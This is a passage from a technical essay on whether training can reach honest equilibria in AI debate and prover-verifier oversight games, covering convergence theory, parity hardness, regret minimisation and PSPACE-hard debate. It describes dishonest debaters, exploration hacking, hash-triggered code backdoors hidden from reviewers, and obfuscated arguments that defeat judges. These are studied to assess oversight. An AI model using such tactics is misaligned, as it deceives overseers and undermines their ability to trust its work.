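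In practice, engineers train every layer, so the loss is not convex. A weaker property, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, can take the place of convexity. Let $F(w)$ be the list of the network's outputs on $n$ training examples, let $y$ be the list of correct outputs, and let $L(w)=\tfrac12\|F(w)-y\|^2$ be the loss. The condition requires that, for some $\mu>0$,

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla L(w)\|^2\ge \mu L(w).$$

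The gradient can then vanish only where the loss is zero, so there are no bad local minima in which training could get stuck. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, the first section's bound on the progress of a gradient step then gives, for steps of size $1/\beta$,

$$L(w_{t+1})\le\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{\beta}\Big)L(w_t).$$

If $\mu/\beta$ is 1/100, for example, about 1,400 steps reduce the loss by a factor of a million.

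Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, show how width produces this condition. Let $J(w)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and let $K(w)=J(w)J(w)^{\top}$, an $n\times n$ matrix known as the tangent kernel. Its entries measure how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. Since $\nabla L=J^{\top}(F-y)$,

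$$\tfrac12\|\nabla L\|^2=\tfrac12(F-y)^{\top}K(F-y)\ge\lambda_{\min}(K)\,L,$$

so the condition holds with $\mu$ equal to the smallest eigenvalue of $K$, wherever that eigenvalue stays above zero.

A network with two weights and one training example illustrates this. If its output is $w_1w_2$ and the correct output is 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The minima form the hyperbola $w_1w_2=1$, so the loss is not convex. But $K$ is the number $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is zero only at the origin, and gradient descent with small steps from a random start almost never ends there.

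This argument fails when the network has fewer weights than examples, because $K$ then always has a zero eigenvalue. The bad points become rare when there are many more weights than examples. Liu and colleagues prove that if a network is wide enough and starts with random Gaussian weights, the condition holds with high probability throughout a ball around the starting point. Each weight has to move only slightly, so $K$ hardly changes. Because the loss falls geometrically, the whole path is short enough to stay inside the ball, and gradient descent reaches zero training loss.

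This theory describes a simplified version of current practice. The largest models train on datasets so big that no setting of the weights may fit them perfectly. Liu and colleagues propose a relaxed condition that has to hold only while the loss is above some small $\epsilon$, which is enough if training stops at a low loss. They conjecture, without proof, that many large systems behave as if they had more weights than constraints along the path that training takes. The case for ordinary training therefore relies more on its success in practice than on proofs.

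Making a network wider also solves only the problem of fitting the training examples, and a network that fits them may still fail on new ones. Livni and colleagues review results showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always learn to predict the outputs of a small two-layer network, even if it uses a different, larger network. Whether training succeeds must therefore also depend on the data. Natural images and text evidently have structure that gradient descent can find, but some simple functions do not.

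### Where gradient descent fails

The best-studied example is parity, the task of deciding whether a chosen subset of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. In an experiment from *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), the subset was random and the network had ten times as many hidden neurons as input bits, more than enough to represent the answer. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

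In parity learning, a guess that gets one member of the subset wrong agrees with the true answer on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a guess that gets every member wrong. The gradient therefore contains almost no information about which subset is correct. According to *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), the variation in the gradient across target functions shrinks exponentially with input length.

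The failure is specific to the training method. When the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination (the textbook way to solve linear equations) finds the subset quickly. But *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that a noisy version of gradient descent on networks with one hidden layer learns nothing useful about any fixed parity above a minimal size. That theorem applies to standard training methods, whereas *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time if the batches are small enough and the initial weights are specially designed, in a way that does not depend on the subset.

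Parities over a few bits are easier. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained fifteen network configurations on inputs of up to 30 bits, of which two to four mattered. Every configuration found the answer within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the random trials, for at least one of the four learning rates they tried. The number of steps grew roughly like $n^{O(k)}$, where $n$ is the number of bits and $k$ is the number that matter, and it grew faster on larger problems. Growth of $n^{O(k)}$ is close to the lower limit for algorithms that learn only from noisy averages over the data. If ten bits out of a thousand mattered, $n^k$ would be $10^{30}$.

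If the labels also contain occasional errors, theorists believe that every algorithm needs about this much time, and several cryptographic schemes depend on that assumption. In this case, experimental results match hardness theory.

A network can be NP-hard to train in the worst case and still be easy to train in practice. Gradient descent also fails on some problems that have fast algorithms, such as learning parity from data without label errors. So even if someone proved that oversight games are not PPAD-hard, the usual training methods might still fail to solve them. Code review could have a similar problem. If a bug appears only when eight settings have a particular combination of values, a reviewer that has identified seven of them may get no more reward than one that has identified none. Such bugs might be rare in ordinary code, but a dishonest coder would have a reason to write them.

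### What changes when the opponent also learns

Ordinary training has four advantages, each of which is weaker in a game. The loss shows whether the network is improving, a held-out test measures success, the data don't change as the network learns, and a slightly imperfect solution is nearly as good as a perfect one.

When one network trains on a fixed task, a lower loss means a better fit. The payoff of a zero-sum game does not measure progress in this way, because it depends only on how the players perform relative to each other. A debater that plays against copies of itself and takes each side equally often has an average payoff of zero, however skilled it is. In the spiralling game $f(x,y)=xy$, the payoff keeps alternating between positive and negative.

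Exploitability would be a better measure. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) uses it to define success, under the name "Nash gap". But exploitability depends on each player's best response, which may be hard to find.

The best reply is that a developer can freeze one debater and train the other against it. Only one debater is then learning, so the developer can watch its payoff rise, and the frozen debater's weakness is at least as large as any increase. A flat loss curve can mislead a developer even when there is no opponent. In many of the parity experiments by Barak and colleagues, the error stayed near chance for most of the run and then suddenly dropped, although other measurements showed steady progress throughout. Freezing one player therefore recovers most of this first advantage, as long as training can find strong responses.

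Held-out tests are also less informative in a game. A developer can run debates on new questions with known answers and count how often the judge reaches the right verdict. This measures the judge only against the debaters that training produced, and a more persuasive debater might fool the same judge on the same questions. The test also has to use questions that someone can check, although debate is meant for questions that people cannot easily check.

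One response is to keep training after deployment, so that the system learns from the questions it receives in use. *Learning Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, notes that this online training can reduce the mismatch between training and use, but that it limits only the average error, so single errors can still occur. That may be good enough for a coding assistant whose mistakes are easy to fix, but it is less reassuring for an AI agent that could do serious damage with one act of sabotage.

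The opponent's learning also changes the training data. Liu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the training inputs and correct outputs stay fixed while the network learns. In a code-review debate, the coder writes much of what the reviewer reads. When the coder learns a new defence, the reviewer's training examples change, and an objection that used to win may stop working.

An optimist can answer that developers successfully train language models with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions. AISI points out that the data shift as the model improves even when there is only one learner. However, an opponent shifts the data in whatever direction hurts the learner. If the chaser and the runner from the first section took turns playing their best responses, every turn would be an easy single-player problem, but the sequence would never settle.

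Width can also help in min-max training, under stronger assumptions. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that two wide networks converge when they take turns updating, if the payoff has a suitable convex-concave form in the networks' outputs. Their proof requires the width to grow with the cube of the number of training examples, compared with linear growth for a single network. They also warn that players who update simultaneously may diverge. The result gives some theoretical support for expecting wide networks to succeed in games too, but it covers debate only if debate payoffs have the required convex-concave form.

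The fourth advantage matters most for a safety case. A classifier that is slightly worse than the best possible one usually makes slightly more mistakes. In a game, a small shortfall in payoff can hide a great deal of dishonesty. Suppose a debater answers dishonestly on a fraction $p$ of questions and would gain $\delta$ on each of them by switching to honest answers. Switching would raise its average payoff by $p\delta$. If training stops once neither player can gain more than $\alpha$, the result guarantees only that

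$$p\le\frac{\alpha}{\delta}.$$

With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\delta=1$, the debater can be dishonest on at most 1 per cent of questions. If a weak judge reduces $\delta$ to 0.02, the debater can be dishonest on up to half of them at the same accuracy. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate has roughly this form, and it requires such high accuracy because its $\delta$ shrinks at every level of subclaims.

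Someone who trusts the analogy can rightly reply that developers partly control the size of $\delta$. A judge who spots flaws more reliably increases the difference in expected reward between honesty and lying, and a protocol with fewer levels or a smaller $\rho$ preserves more of that difference. Developers may then be able to tolerate the imperfect optimisation of ordinary training. But the accuracy that training must reach therefore depends on the judge and the protocol, so the precedent of network training cannot settle the question alone.

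## Convergence theorems for games with special structure

The hardness theorems allow the payoff to be any smooth function of the players' weights. In a debate, the weights affect the payoff only by changing the probabilities of what each debater writes, and the payoff is a simple function of those probabilities. Theorists have used this structure to prove that some learning methods reach an equilibrium. However, the proofs either apply to networks quite unlike language models or assume that the players can already compute best responses.

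### Payoffs as a function of probabilities

A whole strategy is a complete plan for a debate, which fixes what a debater writes for every task and after every transcript it might see. Let $A_{st}$ be the coder's average payoff when the reviewer follows strategy $s$ and the coder follows strategy $t$. A network that samples its text in effect picks a strategy at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights. If $p(x)$ and $q(y)$ are the two lists of probabilities, then

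$$f(x,y)=\sum_{s,t}p_s(x)\,A_{st}\,q_t(y)=p(x)^{\top}A\,q(y).$$

This is the usual expected payoff of a finite game, as in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026). It is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are held fixed. This holds however erratic the judge is, because its verdicts affect only the entries of the table $A$. All the curvature comes from the functions $p(x)$ and $q(y)$, which turn weights into probabilities.

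Bilinearity alone doesn't make a game easy to solve. Any payoff is bilinear if each setting of the weights counts as a strategy, including the payoffs in the hardness proofs. Linear programming solves a bilinear game quickly when the payoff table is small, but the table for a debate is enormous. In *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, a talk on this problem, Hazan put the number of strategies at perhaps $2^{1000}$ and said this might be an underestimate.

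### An easy equilibrium that is worthless

A small example shows how much can go wrong when weights are mapped to probabilities. A prover gives an honest or a flawed answer, and a critic challenges or accepts it. The prover receives the payoff below, and the critic receives its negative.

| | Critic challenges | Critic accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed answer | −1 | 2 |

If the prover is honest with probability $h$ and the critic challenges with probability $c$, the expected payoff is

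$$V(h,c)=2-2h-3c+4hc.$$

The only Nash equilibrium is $h=3/4$, $c=1/2$, with a payoff of 1/2. The prover gives flawed answers a quarter of the time there, so the equilibrium is not honest. A protocol designer would have to change the payoffs to fix that, but this example is about whether training finds the equilibrium.

Suppose each player has one weight, and a softmax (the function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities) gives $h=1/(1+e^{-a})$ and $c=1/(1+e^{-b})$. The gradients are

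$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial a}=h(1-h)(4c-2),\qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial b}=c(1-c)(4h-3).$$

Now suppose the prover is honest 0.1 per cent of the time and the critic challenges 99.9 per cent of the time. The gradients are about 0.002 and −0.003, so neither player can noticeably improve with a small step. Yet the prover's payoff is about −1 when it could get about 1 by always answering honestly, and exploitability is 1.997.

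Any two weights far from zero give such a point, because $h(1-h)$ and $c(1-c)$ shrink towards zero at all four corners of the table. So although a first-order equilibrium in the weights is PPAD-hard to find in general, it can be trivial to find and provide no evidence of honesty.

Gradient training would eventually leave this point because the gradients are never exactly zero. With steps of size one, the prover needs about 500 steps to become honest half the time, or about 500,000 if it starts at one honest answer in a million. The exponential weights rule, which multiplies the odds of honesty by $e$ to the power of its payoff advantage, would need four steps in the first case and seven in the second, so the stall comes entirely from the softmax. Training on sampled text can make the stall worse, because a model that is honest once in a million tries almost never receives a reward for honesty.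 A model engaged in exploration hacking could keep its probability of honesty that low.

### Cycles, and how a penalty stops them

Players who leave the corner may still never reach the equilibrium. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies games that are bilinear in the players' outputs but not in their weights. It proves that in two-strategy games like this one, gradient descent-ascent with infinitely small steps circles the equilibrium forever, while a quantity like the energy of a pendulum stays constant. It also shows that for softmax players who take steps of ordinary size, a similar quantity never falls, so training cannot converge to the equilibrium unless it starts there.

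Averaged over a long run of the idealised process, the prover is honest 75 per cent of the time and the critic challenges 50 per cent of the time, exactly as at the Nash equilibrium. But a developer who stops training and deploys the current prover might get one that is almost never honest. Flokas and colleagues also constructed games in which players starting anywhere in a whole region get permanently stuck. In these games, the function from a player's weights to its probabilities has a local optimum of its own, which can hold the player there whatever the opponent does.

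In a second paper, *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021) found that extra curvature in the payoff stops the cycling. If the payoff is strictly convex in one player's outputs or strictly concave in the other's, the idealised process converges to the true equilibrium from any starting point that can reach it. If the payoff lacks this curvature, a small penalty on each player's outputs supplies it and moves the equilibrium only slightly. However, their proof requires each output to have its own weights, and in a neural network nearly all the outputs share weights.

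### A theorem for two wide networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, whose result on wide networks came up in the previous section, removed the requirement of separate weights. They consider payoffs of the form

$$L(F,G)=I_1(F)+I_2(F,G)-I_3(G),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are the outputs of the two networks on a fixed set of training examples. The coupling term $I_2$ is bilinear. The terms $I_1$ and $I_3$ each depend on one player only and are strongly convex, which means that they curve upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction. Each network has one hidden layer and random Gaussian starting weights, and the players take turns making gradient steps.

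If each hidden layer has on the order of $\mu^2n^3/d$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of inputs, training converges to a Nash equilibrium with high probability. The number of steps grows like

$$\frac{L_0^3}{\mu^3}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

times a factor that depends on the sizes of the networks and the data. Here $L_0$ bounds how fast the gradient of the payoff can change. High accuracy is therefore cheap once the other conditions hold, since each further factor of ten costs the same number of extra steps.

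The proof relies on how strongly a network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. Let $\sigma$ be the smallest response, in any direction, to a unit weight change. When the payoff is strongly convex in the outputs, with constant $\mu$, and $\sigma$ is above zero, the gradient-dominance condition that explains why single-network training succeeds holds for both players with constant $\mu\sigma^2$. Every stationary point is then a Nash equilibrium, so training cannot stall at a worthless stationary point. In the prover-critic game, the response is $h(1-h)$, which was about 0.001 at the bad point, so the constant there would be only about $10^{-6}\mu$.

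As in single-network training, width keeps $\sigma$ away from zero as long as the weights stay close to their initial values. The proof shows that they do by tracking a weighted sum of two gaps that measure how far the players are from equilibrium. The sum shrinks by a constant factor at every step, so the weights move only a short distance in total. The argument only works if the sum is small at the start, and Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis acknowledge that this means the random starting point is already mildly close to equilibrium.

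The paper reports no experiment on this theorem, but it does report one on a related theorem, in which the networks stay fixed and each player adjusts only the input to its own network. In that experiment, both players reached the equilibrium of a penalised version of rock-paper-scissors.

### Whether language-model debate meets the conditions

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis mention debate between language models as a motivation, but the bilinear coupling suits debate only if a network outputs its full list of probabilities over whole strategies, which could have $2^{1000}$ entries. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the payoff contains products of many outputs of the same network. The payoff is usually neither convex nor concave in those outputs.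 It looks more like the payoff in the team games of June 2026, where equilibria are hard to find because teammates cannot coordinate. The theorem therefore requires either an impossibly large output layer or a payoff that debate doesn't have.

A pure debate payoff also lacks strong convexity, since it has no terms that depend on one player alone. Developers could add such terms. They often train language models with a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and this penalty is strongly convex in the probabilities. But it also changes the equilibrium. Suppose the reference model makes a winning objection once in a thousand tries. A debater that always made such objections would incur a penalty of about $6.9\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, so it might forgo a payoff gain of up to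 that size, which is 0.07 when $\beta=0.01$. Reducing this amount to the 2.4 millionths of the prover-estimator example would require a $\beta$ of about $3.5\times10^{-7}$. The factor $1/\mu^3$ in the bound on the number of steps would then be about $2\times10^{19}$. Training might take far fewer steps than the bound, but the theorem would no longer give a reason to expect that.

Like the single-network theorem in the previous section, this one assumes fixed training data, which a debate does not have. One could count every possible transcript as a training example, but the required width grows with the cube of the number of examples. Even for an ordinary dataset of 10,000 examples with 1,000 numbers each, $n^3/d$ is a billion hidden neurons per player.

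The theorem also uses exact gradients, whereas debate training estimates them from sampled text. This noise probably doesn't prevent convergence by itself, because Yang, Kiyavash and He proved convergence for a version of the method that uses random samples, under the same two-sided gradient-dominance condition. Developers also tend to use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. For Adam, *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves convergence only from points near a local equilibrium. Nobody has shown that a language model's depth or pretrained starting weights keep $\sigma$ away from zero. Pretraining might help by putting the debaters near good play, or it might leave them almost certain of particular answers, as in the corner of the prover-critic game.

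Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also assume that an equilibrium exists in the weights. They call this a mild assumption, partly because training keeps the weights in a bounded region. Bounded choices are not enough in general, since the chaser and the runner in the first section have bounded choices but no equilibrium without randomising. *DUEL* (2026), which trains image-reasoning models by self-play, proves that an equilibrium exists for bounded weights, but the equilibrium is mixed, meaning each player draws its network at random.

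The theorem still applies with a learned judge if the developer freezes the judge before training the debaters, because the table $A$ then stays fixed. If the judge keeps learning, $A$ changes as the debaters train, and the theorem does not apply.

A prover-verifier game has better structure in one respect, because the learning verifier is one of the players. If a sneaky prover's reward were exactly the log loss that the verifier tries to minimise, the payoff would be linear in the prover's probabilities and strictly convex in the verifier's. The game would then have the strict curvature required by the 2021 theorem of Flokas and colleagues. The prover's helpful role would still fall outside the theorem, because in that role the prover and verifier cooperate. *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (2026) extends the gradient-dominance approach to games that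 are not zero-sum, but its result also requires the condition that nobody has verified for language models.

### Regret minimisation and best-response oracles

A different approach gives up on finding one good setting of the weights. Each player instead keeps changing its strategy over many rounds and tries to keep its regret low. External regret is the extra payoff that the best single strategy would have earned against the same sequence of opponents:

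$$R_T=\max_{s}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(s,q_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(p_t,q_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the player's own strategy in round $t$, $q_t$ is the opponent's and $u$ is the player's payoff. If both players have low regret, their average strategies $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are close to a Nash equilibrium. Freund and Schapire proved this in 1999, and *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) restates the theorem. The reason is short. Because the payoff is bilinear, a strategy's average payoff against many opponents equals its payoff against the average opponent. When the two regrets are added, the payoffs actually received cancel, since the game is zero-sum, and what remains is exploitability:

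$$\mathcal{E}(\bar p,\bar q)=\frac{R_T^{(1)}+R_T^{(2)}}{T}.$$

This holds no matter how the networks map weights to probabilities, and bilinearity is most useful for debate here. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use this kind of online learning in their proof for prover-estimator debate.

The standard low-regret algorithms keep a number for every strategy, so they cannot handle a game with $2^{1000}$ strategies. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes that an AI system can act as an oracle, a subroutine that answers a certain type of question in one step. A pure oracle takes the opponent's past strategies and returns the single best response to all of them together.

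Surprisingly, this is not enough. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, proved that when each player has $N$ strategies, any algorithm with pure oracles needs time of order $\sqrt N$ in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, to get within 1/4 of the right payoff. For a debate with $2^{1000}$ strategies, that is about $10^{150}$ steps. Play based on exact best responses may also never settle. In fictitious play, the oldest method of this kind, each player responds to the average of its opponent's past moves. Robinson proved in 1951 that it approaches equilibrium in zero-sum games, but *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) shows that for a class of such games it never settles on a single equilibrium.

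A smooth oracle avoids the lower bound by adding a random bonus to each strategy's total payoff before picking the best. The bonuses make the player's next move unpredictable, whereas an opponent can predict and exploit a player that always makes the exact best response to the past. With one call to this oracle per round, a method by Kalai and Vempala keeps expected external regret to order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. This bound depends on the number of strategies, $N$, only through its logarithm, which is about 693 for $N = 2^{1000}$.

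Chen and colleagues add an algorithm that also controls internal regret, the gain from replacing one particular strategy with another every time it was played. Its oracle must search over all such replacements as well as over single strategies. In a large game, low internal regret is little evidence of good play unless external regret is also low, because a player that picks uniformly among $2^{1000}$ texts hardly ever repeats one and so has almost no internal regret.

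Low external regret leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play in which neither player would gain by committing in advance to a single strategy. Low internal regret leads to a correlated equilibrium, in which neither would gain by switching even after learning its assigned strategy. To make the internal-regret result useful in a very large game, Chen and colleagues need extra structure, such as a small set of relevant sentences that earn nearly all the reward. The difference between the two kinds of regret hardly matters in zero-sum debate, where low external regret is enough for the players' average strategies to approach a Nash equilibrium, but it matters more in prover-verifier games with a cooperative role.

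Chen and colleagues also tested the idea on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and the judge. Only the debaters saw the passage. To imitate a smooth oracle, they added noise to the judge's probabilities before showing them to the debaters, had the debaters sample their text at random, or did both. All three variants raised the judge's accuracy, but only the combination did so significantly ($p=0.045$, one-tailed), which is weak evidence after three comparisons. The models' weights never changed, so the experiment did not test whether training reaches an equilibrium. In his talk, Hazan said that the algorithm was not yet practical.

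### How much hardness the oracles remove

The regret theorems avoid the PPAD-hardness results because they concern a different goal, finding a good mixture of networks rather than a single stationary pair of weight settings. With smooth oracles, the number of rounds needed to find a good mixture grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies. So if developers can reliably train a debater to respond well to a fixed mixture of opponents, the presence of a second player does not by itself make debate intractable. This is an important qualification to the worst-case results, because the success of ordinary network training is a stronger precedent for training against a fixed opponent than for training both players at once.

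However, much of the difficulty shifts to the oracle. In a game with quadratic payoffs, for example, computing a best response may require maximising a quadratic polynomial over a box, which is NP-hard in general. The smooth oracle must also behave as if it had drawn a separate random bonus for each of $2^{1000}$ strategies. Noise in the rewards or in text sampling loosely resembles these bonuses, but nobody has proved that it gives the same guarantee.

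The number of rounds required is also a problem. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each player's regret after $T$ rounds is $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, reaching an exploitability of 0.01 takes about 28 million rounds. Reaching $2.4\times10^{-6}$, the figure from the prover-estimator example, takes about $4.8\times10^{14}$. Each round requires a new best response to the opponent's whole history, so following the procedure literally would take 28 million training runs even for the looser target. Starting each run from the previous network would take much less compute, and real debates may need far fewer rounds than the worst case, but these theorems don't guarantee either saving.

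Even after all those rounds, the guarantee covers only the average strategy. To use it, a developer would store the debaters from every round and draw one at random for each question, or train a new network to imitate the mixture, which would add some error. Some methods converge without averaging. *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (2026) proves this for a version of exponential weights that uses the latest payoffs to predict the next ones. The proof requires that the rule have finitely many fixed points and that the product of the two step sizes, times the square of the largest payoff, be at most 1/6. Step sizes of 0.2 meet the second condition in the prover-critic game. But the rule needs a number for every strategy, so it is practical only for small tables.

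Finally, regret is as hard to measure as exploitability, because both depend on the best response. If a reviewer could learn to catch a certain kind of bug but never does so in training, the reviewer's regret stays high while every measured payoff looks stable. If no reviewer of feasible size could catch the bug, regret against feasible strategies may be zero, and the coder can keep writing that bug at equilibrium.

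## Hard instances inside debate itself

The original theory of debate already contains hard games, and they come from a judge that any developer would want. This answers the objection that no real judge would produce the payoffs used in the proofs of the hardness theorems.

### Optimal play and PSPACE

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, even if it needs exponential time. The class contains NP, and nearly all complexity theorists believe that it is much larger than P. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is an efficient judge for which optimal play by the two debaters leads to the right answer.

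Their proof treats a debate as a series of alternating choices. A claimant, who wants a logical formula to come out true, and a challenger, who wants it to come out false, take turns setting its many true-or-false variables, with the claimant going first. Once every variable has a value, the judge only has to substitute the values and check the formula. Deciding which side wins under optimal play is the standard example of a PSPACE-hard problem. In a shorter debate where the claimant sets all the variables in a single move, finding a winning move is still NP-hard, because it means solving an arbitrary set of logical constraints.

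The theorem that shows debate's power therefore also implies that optimal play is PSPACE-hard to compute in general. If an efficient algorithm could compute optimal play for this one judge, we could use it to solve any PSPACE problem efficiently, by running both debaters and reading the judge's verdict.

Debate moves work from the judge to the debaters. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below $2^n$. The claimant states the total and the total for the lower half of the range, the challenger picks the half it disputes, and they repeat this until a single number is left. The judge does some subtraction and tests one number. But the debaters have to know the counts, and the fastest method Irving and colleagues cite takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps, which is about $10^{30}$ for 200-bit numbers. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues,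 2026) shows how little the judge needs to read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. To check a computation with a million logic gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, while one debater writes out the value of every gate.

An optimist can answer that the hardness comes from the questions, not from debate. A single AI system trying to count the primes alone would fail too. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results only analogies, and they don't expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE. They want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. On this view, developers should care only about the questions their models can answer, and PSPACE-hardness does not show that debate fails on those.

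### Games with very large payoff tables

Following the optimist's answer, we might restrict the debaters to strategies they can actually carry out, such as networks of a fixed size. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits to describe. We can estimate one entry of the payoff table by having two such networks debate, but the table has $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ rows, one for each setting of the weights. Complexity theorists call this a succinct zero-sum game, because a short program can compute any entry of an exponentially large table.

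Computing the exact value of a succinct game is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no efficient algorithm, so this result, unlike the PPAD theorems, does not depend on a conjecture. However, it applies to computing exact values, which training does not need.

Approximate values are also hard to compute, for a simpler reason. Suppose each strategy of one player is a proposed solution to a set of logical constraints. The payoff is 1 if the solution satisfies the constraints and 0 otherwise, whatever the opponent does. The value of the game is then 1 if a solution exists and 0 otherwise, so even estimating it roughly is NP-hard.

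The opponent plays no part in that argument, and a 2005 result by Fortnow, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Umans suggests that this is typical. Their randomised algorithm finds nearly optimal mixed strategies for any succinct zero-sum game, provided it can call on a solver for NP problems. This agrees with the regret theorems of the previous section, where most of the difficulty was in finding best responses. At moderate accuracy, then, the size of the payoff table adds little to the pessimist's case beyond the NP-hardness that engineers already face when training a single network.

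### Why dishonest debaters would seek out hard questions

A stronger argument is that debaters write many of the questions in a debate themselves, whereas ordinary training benefits from the structure of natural data. Training rewards a dishonest debater whenever it leads the argument to a point its opponent cannot resolve.

Suppose a reviewer can settle 99.9 per cent of the claims that come up in ordinary code review. A developer who tested the reviewer on a random sample would be satisfied. Now suppose a dishonest coder can structure its defence in a thousand ways, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of resting on a claim the reviewer cannot settle. The chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. The coder doesn't have to plan this, because reinforcement learning makes winning defences more common. Good performance on average questions is therefore weak evidence of good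 performance on the questions a trained opponent would choose.

Irving and colleagues describe a case that involves no difficult mathematics, a debate about the outcome of a simulation with random noise. A dishonest claimant can choose the noise so that the final outcome is extremely unlikely, but a challenger who inspects any one step finds nothing wrong with it.

A coder could achieve something similar with a backdoor that opens only when the hash of an input equals a stored value. A hash function scrambles its input, and nobody knows a much faster way to find an input with a given hash than guessing, so the reviewer could not produce an input that triggers the fault. The reviewer could still object that the code doesn't need the comparison, so the coder would also need an innocent-looking reason for it.

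Training also rewards the honest debater for finding the weakest point in its opponent's case. The pessimist's argument succeeds only if creating an unresolvable subclaim is easier than resolving it. In one clear example it is, even though the main question is easy.

### An obfuscated argument step by step

The example, which *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) discusses in detail, concerns a debate about whether a number is prime. With a small number, it goes like this:

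1. The number is 8,051. It is not prime, because 83 × 97 = 8,051, but the claimant says that it is.
2. Any number that is not prime has a divisor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90. The claimant divides the numbers from 2 to 89 into eight ranges of eleven and makes eight subclaims, each of which states that no number in one range divides 8,051.
3. The challenger runs a quick test. If 8,051 were prime, dividing $2^{8050}$ by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 2,274, so the challenger knows that at least one subclaim is false.
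4. The test gives no hint about which one. If the challenger guesses, it has one chance in eight of disputing the range that contains 83.
5. The claimant splits the disputed range into single numbers, the challenger picks one, and the judge does one division. A challenger who guesses both times wins once in 88 debates.

With a number this small, the challenger can try all 88 divisors. But suppose the number is the product of two random 300-digit primes. There are then roughly $10^{300}$ candidates, and nobody knows a feasible way to find the divisor. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on this difficulty. The quick test still takes a fraction of a second, so both debaters know the argument contains a false step, but neither can find it. The claimant therefore wins almost every time. The judge cannot reject all arguments of this form, because an honest claimant could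 make the same argument about a number that is prime.

In a free-form debate, this challenger could show the judge the remainder of 2,274 and defend that calculation instead. But a model may correctly identify a wrong conclusion without having such a calculation to offer. It may have learned the answer from thousands of training examples, none of which is conclusive on its own.

Obfuscated arguments also arise without cryptography. In tests with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano (*Debate Update*, 2020) found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, and they had no fix. How often this would happen between trained models is less clear. One commenter on the 2024 post notes that an obfuscated argument has to spread its error thinly over many subclaims, which is easy for prime numbers but may be hard elsewhere. The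 post's author replies that weak forms are probably common, because a debater often knows that more work would find a better answer. A challenger with more resources can usually win those cases. The prime-number case is worse because a challenger can find nothing useful short of the divisor itself.

The post also discusses letting the challenger set a test whose answer it knows. The challenger multiplies two primes it has chosen and asks a copy of the claimant that has not seen the debate to locate a factor. If the copy cannot do it, the claimant probably could not have checked its own ranges either. This works for factoring because multiplying two primes is easier than factoring their product. It fails for puzzles that ask for an input whose hash meets a fixed condition, because the challenger would have to solve such a puzzle to know its answer.

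### Writing out the whole argument

A safer remedy is to make the claimant write out the complete argument in steps that a human could check, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) do in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The challenger points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen et al. prove that for a record of $T$ steps, the honest debater needs time of order $T\log T$ and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. In the small example, the claimant would have to write out all 88 divisions, and the challenger would find the false one by reading them. With the 600-digit number, the claimant could never finish writing the record, so it could not make the obfuscated argument.

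The protocol also handles random noise. Each debater supplies a random number, and the fractional part of their sum determines the outcome of a step, so neither debater can choose the noise alone. The honest side wins at least three-fifths of the time, provided small errors in predicting human judgements do not add up too much. Averaging many survey answers meets this condition, but checking whether the number of yes answers is odd does not, because one wrong answer reverses the result.

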